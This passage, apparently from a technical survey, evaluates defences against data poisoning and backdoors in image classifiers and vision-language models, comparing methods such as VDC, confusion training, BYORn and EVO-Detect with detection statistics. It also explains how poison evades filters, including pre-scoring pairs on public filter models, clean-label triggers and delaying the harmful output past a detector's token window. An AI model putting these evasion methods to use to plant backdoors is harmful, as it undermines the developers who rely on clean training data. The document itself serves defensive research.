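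| SCAn | Yes | 95.46% / 2.81% | 90.01% / 1.83% | 68.04% / 1.95% |
| STRIP | Yes | 68.74% / 10.49% | 82.37% / 11.84% | 78.43% / 10.90% |
| Frequency analysis | Yes | 74.29% / 18.34% | 17.18% / 1.59% | 62.06% / 45.36% |
| SPECTRE | No | 77.20% / 22.29% | 45.58% / 50.48% | 87.43% / 46.30% |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | 59.78% / 49.03% | 45.51% / 50.49% | 19.93% / 21.66% |
| D-BR | No | 51.09% / 6.93% | 34.96% / 12.96% | 9.28% / 9.03% |

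D-BR is a 2022 method that separates samples by a measure of their sensitivity.

On CIFAR-10, confusion training is competitive with VDC. Its rates imply that it missed about 93 of the 4,500 poisoned pictures and flagged about 220 clean ones. VDC missed about four but flagged about 1,250 clean ones. After retraining, the attacks succeeded 1.98% of the time with confusion training and 1.63% with VDC, and clean accuracy was 93% with both. Someone who already has 2,000 verified pictures would gain very little from VDC on this dataset. VDC has a clear advantage on the ImageNet subsets, because confusion training found none of the poisoned images with the warping trigger.

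VDC's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is 2.75% for all six attacks, and it is also constant across attacks on each of the other two datasets. The rate stays constant because VDC judges each clean image alone, and changes to other images don't affect the image, label or questions it uses. The match to the second decimal suggests that the researchers also left the same images clean each time. SCAn's rate varied between 2.59% and 2.99% because it fits its model to the whole dataset.

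The six identical figures are thus one measurement. A defender can estimate the false positive rate once on trusted data of the same kind and expect it to hold for any attack.

The true positive rates in the table cover only one target class per dataset, because every attack targeted the dataset's first class. VDC therefore asked about the same class for every poisoned image in a dataset. On CIFAR-10 that class is "airplane", which is easy to tell from a frog or a truck.

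An experiment with accidental labelling errors gives a better idea of how VDC would handle other targets, because the wrong labels were spread over all classes. Zhu and colleagues gave 40% of the images a wrong label, either at random or by moving each label to the next class in the list. VDC found about 99% of both kinds of error on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100 it found 95% of the random errors and 92% of the shifted ones, and on ImageNet-Dog it found 97% and 92%. The shifted labels may have been harder to detect because neighbouring classes in ImageNet are often related. An attacker who picks a target similar to the source class would probably also evade VDC more often than the 99.94% in the table implies.

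VDC's false positive rate on the dog pictures was 7.9% in this experiment and 4.12% in the poisoning test. Both sets of pictures came from the same dataset, so something else must have changed, perhaps the questions.

Lowering the poisoning rate barely changed VDC's detection and false positive rates. With 450 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10 instead of 4,500, it found 99.85% of them at a false positive rate of 2.72%. But it still flagged about as many clean pictures, so only one in four flagged pictures was poisoned, compared with nearly four in five at the higher poisoning rate. If just five of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned, a share closer to those in the web-scale attacks, VDC would still discard more than 1,300 clean pictures to remove them.

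### Why some baselines scored near chance

A check that flags 50% of the clean images and 46% of the poisoned ones is slightly worse than flagging images at random. Zhu and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, so the poor results could be due to either the methods or the tests. For spectral signatures and SPECTRE, the published numbers suggest that the test design was at fault.

On ImageNet-100, the researchers moved 50 images from each of the 99 other classes into the target class, which left it with 4,950 poisoned images and 500 clean ones. Both methods look for a small group that differs from the majority of its class, but in this test the clean images were the smaller group.

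The arithmetic fits this explanation exactly. For most of the attacks, spectral signatures found 44.95% of the poisoned images and flagged 50.55% of the clean ones. These rates would result if a program deleted the highest-scoring half of every class and all 500 clean images in the target class scored higher than every poisoned one. The program would delete 2,725 of the 5,450 images in the target class, made up of the 500 clean images and 2,225 of the 4,950 poisoned ones, or 44.95%. Adding half of each of the other 99 classes gives 22,775 clean deletions, or 50.55%. So the scores seem to have separated the two groups perfectly, but the method flagged the high-scoring images, which were the clean ones.

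Spectral signatures assumes that poison is a small minority of the target class, as it was in all of Tran, Li and Mądry's original tests. Zhu and colleagues' low-rate test on CIFAR-10 was close to this, with 450 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones in the class. In that test, spectral signatures found 92% to 100% of the poison for five of the six attacks, but only 3% for TrojanNN. SPECTRE found 98% on average, at a false positive rate of 5.9%. After retraining, the attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time with SPECTRE and 1.1% with VDC.

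The claim that VDC is more robust to the poisoning rate is therefore true but less impressive. VDC does much better than these two methods when poison fills half of a class or more, which few attackers would risk. At lower rates SPECTRE does nearly as well, though it still deletes about twice as many clean images.

Some of the other weak results depend on how the researchers set up the methods. STRIP flagged about 10% of clean images on every dataset because they had fixed its threshold to reject that share. For frequency analysis, they used the original detector on CIFAR-10 but trained a small new one for the ImageNet subsets. On ImageNet-100, the new detector found 95% of the TrojanNN images but less than 4% of the images from each of the other attacks. A better-trained detector might have found more.

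### What happens after retraining

Removing the samples that VDC flagged cut the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 1.63%. The highest remaining rate was 4.41%, for TrojanNN. With SCAn, the average was 13.94%. SCAn found 99.47% of the images poisoned with the stripe trigger and missed about 24, but that attack still succeeded 20% of the time.

VDC's advantage is larger when the dataset also contains ordinary mistakes. In the mixed dataset with 9% poison and 10% accidental errors, the two kinds of damage affected the trained model differently:

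| Screen | Attack success after retraining | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 86.2% |
| SCAn | 4.3% | 85.7% |
| Confusion training | 12.6% | 85.7% |
| SimiFeat-V | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| VDC | 2.0% | 92.2% |

SCAn and confusion training removed most of the poisoned samples but kept the mislabelled images, so accuracy didn't recover. SimiFeat-V, which compares each label with the labels of similar images, found 75% of all the bad samples but left enough poisoned ones for most of the attacks to work. VDC removed both the poisoned and the mislabelled samples. For a team with carelessly labelled data, the gain in accuracy may matter as much as the protection against poisoning.

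The gain was even larger on ImageNet-100 with 40% random errors and no poison. A model trained on the uncleaned data reached 31% accuracy. The best of the other methods raised this to 40%, and VDC raised it to 67%.

### Choosing the questions

Zhu and colleagues tried VDC with only general questions and with only label-specific ones. Both versions did worse than using both kinds together, and the label-specific questions contributed slightly more. In a separate test on ImageNet-100, results improved with more questions.

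The content of the questions matters as well as their number, because questions can overlap. For "dumbbell", GPT-3.5 wrote both "Does the image show a dumbbell?" and "Is there a dumbbell in the image?" These will nearly always get the same answer, so asking both effectively counts one vote twice. Other questions concern facts that no photograph can show, such as whether an animal is known for its crowing. The model has to recognise the animal before it can answer, and if it misidentifies the animal, it will get every such question wrong.

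The questions can also be too broad to distinguish the labelled class from similar ones. The six for "gorilla" ask whether the animal is a type of gorilla, is known for its intelligence, is known for its strength, is a primate, lives in forests or jungles, and has a large, robust body. If an image of a chimpanzee is labelled "gorilla", a model that correctly recognizes the animal would still answer "yes" to intelligence, strength, primate and forests. It would answer "no" to gorilla and perhaps to the large body, and both descriptions would mention a chimpanzee. That makes four expected replies out of eight, a score of 0.5, so the wrong label stays in.

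To deal with this problem in ImageNet-Dog, the researchers changed the prompt to ask for questions that distinguish one breed from another. One of the general templates asks the model to describe the breed and its distinguishing features. Anyone who screens data with similar classes needs to do the same. A quick test is to ask the model each class's questions about clean images of the most similar class and discard the questions it often answers with "yes".

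The expected answer to every label-specific question in VDC is also "yes", so a model that tends to agree would give wrong labels high scores. Adding a few questions whose expected answer is "no" would expose this tendency, but the program that checks the replies would then need the expected answer to each question.

### Choosing the model that answers

When Zhu and colleagues replaced InstructBLIP with Otter, another open model from 2023, the true positive rate stayed above 96% for every attack on CIFAR-10. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular model. But both models belong to the same generation, so the published scores are little help in predicting how well a screen built today would perform.

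A better model would presumably help most with reducing false positives and telling similar classes apart, since the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 had almost no room to improve. Some errors would remain with any model, because a picture of 32 by 32 pixels may not contain the detail needed to answer a question. Zhu and colleagues name wrong replies as VDC's second limitation, after clean-label attacks, and reasonably expect the problem to shrink as models improve. Anyone who changes the model has to measure the false positive rate again, since the old figure no longer applies.

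### What the questions cost

The cost of VDC has three parts, one for each step. Let *K* be the number of classes, *N* the number of images, *g* and *l* the numbers of general and label-specific questions, *T* the time for one use of the text model and *T′* the time for one reply about a picture. The total time then grows with:

*T·K·l* + *T′·(g + l)·N* + *T·g·N*

The first term covers writing the questions, the second covers answering them, and the third covers checking the descriptions. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the first term covers 40 questions and is negligible. The second covers 300,000 replies about images, and the third covers 100,000 judgements by the text model.

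A program can reduce the number of replies needed by stopping as soon as the result is certain. With six questions, three expected replies guarantee a score of at least 0.5. If the yes-or-no questions come first, a clear picture with the right label can pass after three replies, and the text model has no description to judge. Most images in a typical dataset are clean, so stopping early could avoid about half of the replies or more.

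Free-text captions are harder to check because nearly every caption is different. The program can't reuse one set of questions for thousands of images, so the first term also grows with the number of images. For five billion pairs with six questions each, the vision-language model would give 30 billion replies. At an assumed tenth of a second per reply, that would take about 830,000 GPU-hours, roughly four times the earlier estimate for pre-training a CLIP model on the same data. Asking questions about every pair is practical for a dataset of thousands or perhaps millions of images, but hardly for a web-scale one.

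### A harder test by other researchers

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested VDC against 19 attacks, most of them on captioned images or on the question-and-answer data that developers use to fine-tune vision-language models. On average, VDC found 46.9% of the poisoned samples, the highest rate of the three existing filters compared, and flagged 23.0% of the clean ones. VDC was not designed for much of this data, and the researchers were introducing a competing filter, which did far better, but the gap between these figures and VDC's original results is still large.

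The table shows some of the individual results. The last column shows by how many percentage points screening with VDC lowered the attack's success rate.

| Attack | Data | True positive rate | False positive rate | Reduction in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | Web captions | 98.4% | 31.0% | 87.5 |
| BadCLIP | Web captions | 94.9% | 31.0% | 62.9 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | Web captions | 93.8% | 31.1% | −0.1 |
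| BadCLIP++ | Web captions | 89.7% | 31.0% | 24.0 |
| Targeted poisoning | Web captions | 32.0% | 31.0% | 0.0 |
| VL-Trojan | Instructions | 86.2% | 16.2% | 96.0 |
| Shadowcast | Instructions | 14.0% | 23.4% | 0.2 |
| MP-Nav | Instructions | 0.0% | 23.4% | 0.8 |

VDC did well against the patch backdoor, the attack most similar to the frog example. It failed against Shadowcast and MP-Nav, which use text that plausibly matches the image. Against both, VDC was less likely to flag a poisoned sample than a clean one.

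VDC's failure on targeted poisoning is more surprising, because the attack attaches false captions to a picture, which is the kind of mismatch VDC should detect. Simple CLIP similarity found every one of these samples. VDC may fail because the attack repeats a single picture many times. If the model misreads that picture once, it will make the same mistake on every copy, so the errors don't average out.

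VDC's false positive rates support the point about judging each image alone. The rate stayed between 31.00% and 31.11% across all five attacks on web captions, which used the same 100,000-pair subset of Conceptual Captions. It was about 10% on COCO, whose captions were written by people to describe the images. Web captions are often vague or off the subject, so part of the 31% may be pairs that don't match. Removing those does little harm, but a developer might not expect to lose nearly a third of the dataset.

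In another test, the text described a change to the image instead of its content. VDC flagged 65.5% of the clean samples, as one would expect from a method that relies on the text describing the image.

Captions can't explain all the high false positive rates, though. In the two of the 19 tests that used CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured rates of 25.2% and 24.0%, about nine times the 2.75% that Zhu and colleagues had measured on that dataset. Li and colleagues used official implementations and recommended settings where these were available, so the difference may come from the questions, the wording of the labels or the answering model. Until someone explains it, it would be risky for a defender to plan around the 2.75%.

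VDC found 93.8% of the ToxicTextCLIP samples, yet the attack worked as well as before, so a high true positive rate again did not guarantee protection. The 87.5-point reduction for the patch backdoor also calls for some caution, because most results for that attack move in steps of 12.5 points, which suggests that they come from very few test images.

### Other screens that put the question to a model

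MFBD is a similar backdoor defence that Rui Huang and colleagues published in *Neural Networks* in 2026. Its full title describes it as "model-free". Li and colleagues say both MFBD and VDC use pretrained vision-language models to find inconsistencies between a picture and its text, but they did not test MFBD.

*From Detection to Correction* (2025) aims to protect face recognition by finding triggers, so it asks several vision-language models whether each image is poisoned or clean, rather than whether it matches its label. The majority decides. The vote wrongly marked as poisoned five clean images from PubFig and one from LFW, both face datasets, and two from CIFAR-10. These are counts, so they can't be compared with VDC's percentages.

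The voting arrangement could also be useful in a label check. VDC collects all its votes from one model, which may misread a blurred airplane the same way six times. In *From Detection to Correction*, individual models sometimes disagreed with the majority, so a second model could correct some of the first one's mistakes, though every question would have to be asked twice.

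## Screening by similarity, likelihood and trained detectors

A defender can screen data with a vision-language model without asking it questions. The model can compare an image with its text, compute how probable a training response is, or learn from examples to recognise triggers. A defender who has fine-tuned a model on the suspect data can also measure how that model processes each sample. These approaches detect different things and need different inputs.

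| Approach | What it measures | Extra data | Model trained on the suspect data? | Work per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Whether image and text match | None | No | One pass through an image encoder, plus one for each new text |
| Likelihood | Whether a response is plausible for the image and prompt | None | No | One pass through a model that generates text |
| Trained detector | Whether the image resembles known manipulated images | Clean images and manipulated copies | No | One pass through an image encoder |
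| Signals inside the model | Whether the model processes the sample abnormally | None, or a few dozen clean samples | Yes | Two to four seconds in the tests below |

### Similarity filters for web data

Builders of web-scale datasets already use CLIP's cosine similarity to remove pairs whose image and text don't match. According to Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, LAION-5B's maintainers extracted roughly 20 to 30 billion web addresses with accompanying text. About 12 to 15 billion pairs remained after they downloaded the images and removed broken and duplicate ones, and about 5.85 billion remained after the CLIP filter. DataComp, a benchmark for ways of selecting training data, supplies a shared pool of 12.8 billion pairs. One of its baseline filters keeps the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity.

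The method takes little compute because the program encodes each image and each distinct text only once. For CIFAR-10, that means encoding 50,000 images and ten labels, whereas VDC needs 300,000 replies. The defender can also store the embeddings and try another threshold without running the model again.

With a fixed list of labels, the defender can check whether another label scores higher than the given one, instead of using an absolute threshold. Suppose the patched frog scores 0.19 for "a photo of an airplane" and 0.27 for "a photo of a frog", while a blurred airplane scores 0.20 for "airplane" and less for everything else. A threshold of 0.21 would flag both pictures, while comparing labels would flag only the frog. Web captions come with no list of alternatives, so filters for web data have to use a threshold or keep a fixed share of the pairs.

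A quality filter only has to improve the data on average, so it can do its job well and still leave enough poison for a backdoor. Poison can pass such a filter in several ways:

- The maintainers run the filter when they build the index, so it never scores a picture that a split-view attack swaps in later. Anyone who downloads the dataset would have to compute the similarities again.
- The filtering model is often public. An attacker can score candidate pairs on it and publish only those that pass.
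- Clean-label poison scores about as high as any other well-matched pair.

Poisoned pairs that pass the filter also make up a larger share of the smaller dataset. If every poisoned pair is in the top 30% that the filter keeps, the poisoning rate rises by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, although the number of poisoned pairs stays the same.

Some curation pipelines don't use text. To build the training data for DINOv2, the image model that Dey and Islam used for their label audit, its developers searched 1.2 billion web images for pictures similar to those in curated collections such as ImageNet, which gave them 142 million. This kind of search would probably retrieve a photograph of an airplane with a small patch in one corner, because it is still very similar to other photographs of airplanes. There is also no caption to check the picture against.

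### Likelihood of the training response

Developers often fine-tune a vision-language model on examples that consist of an image, a prompt and the desired response. A pretrained model can score such a response without writing one of its own. For each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability from the image, the prompt and the preceding tokens. The average negative log-likelihood of a response *y* with *n* tokens is:

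*L*(*y*) = −(1/*n*) Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | image, prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

A high value means that the model finds the response surprising. Taking the exponential of *L* gives the perplexity, another common measure.

Suppose we give the model the image of the patched frog and ask the model what it shows. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Response | Token probabilities | Average negative log-likelihood |
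|---|---|---|
| "a green frog" | 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | (0.22 + 1.20 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.51 |
| "a passenger plane" | 0.8, 0.01, 0.7 | (0.22 + 4.61 + 0.36) / 3 = 1.73 |

Nearly all the difference comes from the word "passenger", because "plane" is no longer surprising after it. When the difference is concentrated in one word, long responses are harder to screen. If 49 tokens in a 50-token response average 0.30 and the other is as surprising as "passenger", the overall average rises only to 0.39. Ordinary variation between responses could easily hide that increase.

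*BYORn* (Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence on the same kind of evidence, the observation that responses in poisoned samples are often implausible to a pretrained model given the image and the text. The method keeps the suspicious sample but replaces its response with one that the model generates, hence the name "Bootstrap Your Own Responses". The patched frog would then stay in the training data with a response such as "a green frog". This breaks the link between the white square and "airplane", and might even teach the model being trained to ignore the square.

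A false positive also does less harm when the response is replaced than when the sample is deleted, because the developer keeps the image and loses only whatever new information the original response contained. The replacement happens during fine-tuning, so the full method is a way of training rather than a screen run beforehand. However, it doesn't require a model already fine-tuned on the suspect data, and a defender could use likelihood scores alone to choose samples for review.

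Sabolić and colleagues also justify their training objective mathematically, by showing that its gradient matches that of an estimated upper bound on the model's expected loss on clean data. However, a model can have a low loss on clean data and still contain a backdoor.

The tests of normal performance included question answering, captioning and describing the differences between two pictures. Sabolić and colleagues obtained 88.9% accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. On the captioning datasets COCO and Flickr30k, their CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with captions written by people, were 90.9 and 62. According to *BYORn*, the method consistently improved robustness to backdoors, including under adaptive attacks designed to circumvent it.

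The main assumption behind this screening is that the attacker's response looks implausible. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tests a text-only attack for which this is false. The attacker poisons examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the poisoned reasoning reads much like clean reasoning. In a test on 100 poisoned and 100 clean samples, a perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned ones also removed 18% of the clean ones, so deleting samples at random would have worked slightly better. Language models that rated the reasoning couldn't separate the two groups either.

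With images, the defender can also check whether a response matches the picture, which wasn't possible in this experiment. For example, "a passenger plane" is fluent English but implausible as a response to a picture of a frog. A response that fits both the picture and the prompt would still be as hard to detect as the poisoned reasoning.

The model can also assign a low probability to correct responses. People often fine-tune a model because it has little knowledge of their field, and the right name for a rare condition on a medical scan may get a very low probability. Before using a likelihood threshold on specialised data, a defender should check how many trusted samples it would flag.

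### Detectors trained to recognise triggers

A defender can train a detector on images with and without known triggers and ignore the suspect dataset's labels, because the white square on the frog is an artefact whether the label is "frog" or "airplane". Such a detector could flag clean-label poison that has a trigger, but it can't find an unaltered frog with the wrong label. It is therefore a statistical check, even if the defender builds it from a vision-language model.

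Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, built one from CLIP. They compared each image with two texts, which began with the same three adjustable vectors, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and ended with either "clean" or "backdoored". The three vectors started out as the embeddings of "a photo of". The text encoder *f* turned the prompts into embeddings of length 1:

*T*₁ = *f*(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, "clean") / ‖*f*(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, "clean")‖

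*T*₂ = *f*(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, "backdoored") / ‖*f*(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, "backdoored")‖

For an image with embedding *I*, also scaled to length 1, the scores are 100 × (*I* · *T*₁) and 100 × (*I* · *T*₂), and the higher score determines the image's class. This is the cosine comparison that quality filters use, but the texts describe the state of the image instead of its content.

This technique, called prompt tuning, trains only the three vectors of 512 numbers each and leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. Accuracy was much higher with the learned vectors than with the ordinary phrase "a photo of", which gave between 50% and 54% on CIFAR-10. CLIP therefore doesn't seem to have a ready-made concept of a backdoored image.

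To test the detector on unfamiliar triggers, the researchers trained it on five kinds of trigger and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each kind had been the unfamiliar one. Half of the test images were clean, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (traffic signs), and also trained on one and tested on the other. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

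| Trigger left out of training | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | From GTSRB to CIFAR-10 | From CIFAR-10 to GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 96.1 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 76.5 |
| Trojan square | 96.4 | 95.7 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| l2-inv | 93.9 | 94.4 | 75.0 | 78.8 |
| l0-inv | 96.5 | 87.0 | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| BadNets square | 75.5 | 85.0 | 75.7 | 70.9 |
| BadNets pixels | 58.9 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| **Average** | **86.2** | **86.2** | **75.3** | **73.5** |

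Despite the 86% average, the method nearly fails on the pixel triggers. Stein and colleagues suggest that changing a few pixels barely affects the overall features that CLIP's image encoder captures. If so, better prompt wording won't help much. A conditional prompt, which a small network adjusts for each image, would face the same limit if the network worked from those features.

Calling the left-out triggers "unseen" is also fairly generous, because the six triggers are three pairs, each from one attack method. When the researchers left out the Trojan square, the detector had still trained on the Trojan watermark. Leaving out both triggers in a pair would be a harder test. The drop of 11 to 13 points on a different dataset suggests that the detector partly learned what triggers look like on a particular kind of picture.

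Accuracy on a balanced test is a poor predictor of precision on a real dataset. Suppose the detector correctly classifies about 86% of poisoned images and 86% of clean ones. If 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned, it flags 43 of them along with nearly 7,000 clean images, a precision of about 0.6%. The detector might work as a quick first pass before a slower check, but it is too imprecise to justify deleting images on its own.

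Gupta and Passerone tested twenty detectors on 176,200 images, most of them pictures of faces. The detectors were four standard classifiers, each trained on five different amounts of data to separate embeddings of normal and manipulated images. The embeddings came from ImageBind, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that places images, text, sound and other data in a shared embedding space. Gupta and Passerone trained the classifiers on between 10% and 50% of a set of 500 normal and 500 manipulated ImageNet pictures and tested them on the rest.

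The support vector machine, which separates the two groups with a boundary in the embedding space, was right every time, even after training on only 100 pictures. The other three classifiers mostly scored between 97% and 100%. The support vector machine also did best on the larger sets of ImageNet pictures and faces.

But the researchers manipulated the pictures with adversarial noise, not backdoor triggers. They computed small pixel changes to make an existing classifier give wrong answers, which cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to about 8%. They didn't train a victim model on the noisy pictures, so the study doesn't show that these pictures would work as poison. It also doesn't show that the detectors would recognise a trigger such as a white square or a faint cartoon.

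The face pictures tested whether the detectors work on new subjects, but their noise came from projected gradient descent, the same method used in training. Only 200 pictures tested other kinds of noise, 100 for each of two methods, and that test included no clean pictures. The detectors did well on the first method, a one-step version of projected gradient descent. They did worse on the second, the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. As with Stein and colleagues' pixel triggers, detection was weakest where the change was subtle.

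### Signals inside a fine-tuned model

Some methods screen fine-tuning data with the victim model. The developer fine-tunes it on the suspect data, measures how it processes each sample, removes the suspicious samples and fine-tunes again on the rest. Developers often fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, so the extra run takes far less compute than pre-training. But the developer has to create a possibly backdoored model before scoring any samples, and must not deploy it.

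*Backdoor Cleaning Without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-Tuning* (Rong et al., 2025) describes BYE, which computes the entropy of a model's attention weights. These weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. STRIP applies the same entropy formula to a model's predictions.

If a model spreads its attention equally over four image regions, the entropy of the attention weights is ln 4, or 1.39. If one region has a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17. A backdoored model processing the patched frog may concentrate its attention on the white square in this way. BYE measures the entropy in the model's layers, clusters the samples and removes the suspicious ones, without needing a clean subset. Rong and colleagues report attack success rates close to zero after cleaning.

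A harmful phrase in the prompt may not focus the model's attention on any part of the image. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents EVO-Detect, which is meant to handle triggers in the image, the text or both. The method tracks the model over the first five tokens of its response and combines two sets of measurements, called attention flow and logits flow.

Attention flow consists of the share of attention on the image, the entropy, and how much the pattern of attention changes from one token to the next. Logits flow measures how much the prediction depends on each part of the input. At each token *t*, the program computes the model's predictions from the full input, from the text alone and from the image alone. It then measures the Jensen-Shannon distance between them, which is zero for identical predictions:

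*ℓ*ₜ(text) = JS(full, text alone)

*ℓ*ₜ(image) = JS(full, image alone)

*g*ₜ = *ℓ*ₜ(image) − *ℓ*ₜ(text)

Removing the patched frog image also removes the square, so the prediction changes a lot. Removing the question changes it little, because the square is enough to produce "airplane". If the two distances are 0.60 and 0.05, the gap *g* is 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55. The answer to an ordinary question about a picture may depend on both inputs, with distances of, say, 0.40 and 0.30 and a gap of −0.10. A trigger in the text would push the gap in the positive direction.

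Clean samples can have unusual gaps too, so EVO-Detect compares each sample's measurements with the median for 64 clean reference samples. It also uses controls, such as images with harmless noise, to discount differences that occur without a backdoor. If *m* is the size of one difference and *c* is the 90th percentile of that difference among the controls, its contribution to the final score is essentially:

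min(κ, max(0, *m* − γ*c*) / *c*)

Here γ is a safety margin of at least 1, and κ limits the influence of any single measurement. The program averages the contributions, weighting attention flow and logits flow equally, and flags samples that score higher than 90% of the controls.

Huang, Xie and colleagues tested six attacks on two recent vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5, with four datasets. One baseline, TCAP, measures how attention is divided among the system instructions, the image and the user's text. The first three numeric columns show the attack success rate after retraining, and the last shows average performance on clean data, all in per cent.

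| Defence | Image triggers | Text triggers | Triggers in both | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 74.9 |
| BYE | 69.7 | 83.4 | 81.3 | 70.0 |
| TCAP | 36.0 | 43.4 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 74.4 |

Attacks succeeded surprisingly often against BYE, given the near-zero rates that Rong and colleagues report. BYE's design explains why it struggles with text triggers, but it should suit a visible patch. On ScienceQA, the patch attack still succeeded 42% of the time with Qwen3-VL and 84% with InternVL2.5. Huang, Xie and colleagues used the same attacks, data and retraining procedure for every method, but BYE competes with their own method. Many of the baseline scores are also simple fractions such as 4/9 and 8/9, which suggests small test sets.

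EVO-Detect performed worse on ScienceQA than it did on average. Attacks with a trigger in the text, or in both image and text, still succeeded between 9% and 17% of the time. Cleaning data poisoned with the warping trigger also cut Qwen3-VL's accuracy on clean questions from 89.8% to 80.0%.

The method needs only a small clean subset, and 16 reference samples worked about as well as 64. Performance held up fairly well when up to 5% of the references were poisoned, but fell substantially at 10%. Scoring took about four seconds per sample, roughly twice as long as BYE or TCAP. At that speed, 100,000 samples would take about 111 hours on one processor, plus the time for the two fine-tuning runs.

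An attacker who knows that EVO-Detect follows only five tokens can start the response normally and delay the harmful part. Huang, Xie and colleagues tested this with triggers in both image and text. With a seven-token delay, the attack succeeded 43.3% of the time after screening. Following twelve tokens instead of five cut this to 3.3%, but attacks with a five-token delay still succeeded 13.3% of the time against the longer window. They recommend a longer or sliding window for high-risk data, although scoring would then take more computation.

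## Combining statistical and semantic checks in one pipeline

A hybrid pipeline runs a statistical check and a semantic check on the same data and combines the results. The defender can do this in at least four ways:

- **Agreement:** flag an image only if both checks flag it.
- **Either:** flag an image if at least one check flags it.
- **Routing:** run the statistical check on everything, then question the vision-language model only about the images it flags.
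- **Iteration:** start a classifier with help from a multimodal model, let it pick out images that look clean, retrain it on them, and repeat.

VDC and confusion training are convenient for comparing the first three because Zhu and colleagues ran both on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The first two rows of the table below give their average rates.

### The arithmetic

If the two checks make errors independently and have true positive rates *t*₁ and *t*₂, flagging only the images that both checks flag catches *t*₁*t*₂ of the poisoned images, and flagging those that either check flags catches 1 − (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂). The same formulas give the combined false positive rates when the checks' individual false positive rates are used instead. The counts below are for 4,500 poisoned and 45,500 clean images.

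| Design | True positive rate | False positive rate | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged | Images questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDC alone | 99.91% | 2.75% | 4 | 1,251 | 50,000 |
| Confusion training alone | 97.94% | 0.48% | 93 | 218 | 0 |
| Agreement | 97.85% | 0.013% | 97 | 6 | 50,000 |
| Either | over 99.99% | 3.2% | fewer than 1 | 1,464 | 50,000 |
| Routing | 97.85% | 0.013% | 97 | 6 | about 4,600 |

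Agreement and routing flag the same images, because neither can flag an image that confusion training passes. Routing just skips the vision-language model's questions about those images. Confusion training flags about 4,407 poisoned images and 218 clean ones, so at six questions per image, the model gives about 28,000 replies instead of 300,000. The defender still needs the extra training runs and verified images that confusion training requires.

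If a flag from either check is enough to reject an image, the defender can skip VDC's questions only for the 4,600 images that confusion training has already flagged, and still has to run VDC on almost the whole dataset.

### How much depends on independence

For the poisoned images in this example, it hardly matters whether the two checks are independent. If one check finds 99.91% of them and the other finds 97.94%, the share that both find must be between 97.85% and 97.94%.

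Whether the errors are independent matters much more for the clean images. The two sets of false flags could share between zero and 218 images, compared with the six expected under independence. The false positive rate when both checks must agree could therefore be as high as 0.48%, about 36 times the figure in the table. The either rule is less affected, with a false positive rate between 2.75% and 3.23%.

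Statistical and semantic checks may well wrongly flag the same clean images, because some pictures are hard for any model. A dark or badly cropped picture of an airplane can cause VDC to give wrong answers and can also lie far from the other airplanes in a trained model's embeddings. Confusion training may be an exception, because it flags the images that the disrupted model still fits, and unclear pictures are hard to fit. A defender can measure the overlap by adding test poison to trusted data and running both checks on the combined set.

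Errors on poisoned images depend heavily on the attack. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested confusion training on Wicked Oddities, a clean-label attack that selects the most effective images to poison. The attack's three variants succeeded 90% to 94% of the time without a defence and 57% to 81% of the time after screening with confusion training. VDC also can't detect clean-label poison, so the either rule would presumably fall far short of 99.99% on this attack.

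### When routing loses the poison

Averages over several attacks can also hide a method's complete failure on one of them. On ImageNet-100, confusion training missed every image poisoned with WaNet, which warps images slightly, while VDC found 99.94% of them. If a defender had sent VDC only the images that confusion training flagged, VDC would not have checked any of the WaNet images. Flagging an image when either method flagged it would have kept VDC's 99.94% detection rate, with a false positive rate of at most 2.24%.

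Replacing confusion training with another statistical check wouldn't have solved the problem. The table shows what share of the WaNet images each check found.

| Check | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 95.16% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SCAn | 90.93% | 58.97% | 12.54% |
| SPECTRE | 88.24% | 45.09% | 53.19% |
| STRIP | 3.82% | 3.11% | 3.47% |
| VDC | 99.96% | 99.94% | 98.89% |

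SPECTRE also flagged about half of the clean images on the ImageNet subsets. On ImageNet-Dog, besides the problem with WaNet, confusion training found only 15% of the images with the stripe trigger.

A good router needs a high true positive rate on every plausible attack. A fairly high false positive rate is acceptable, because the semantic check will clear most of the clean images the router sends on. Confusion training makes the opposite trade-off, producing very few false positives but occasionally missing an attack entirely.

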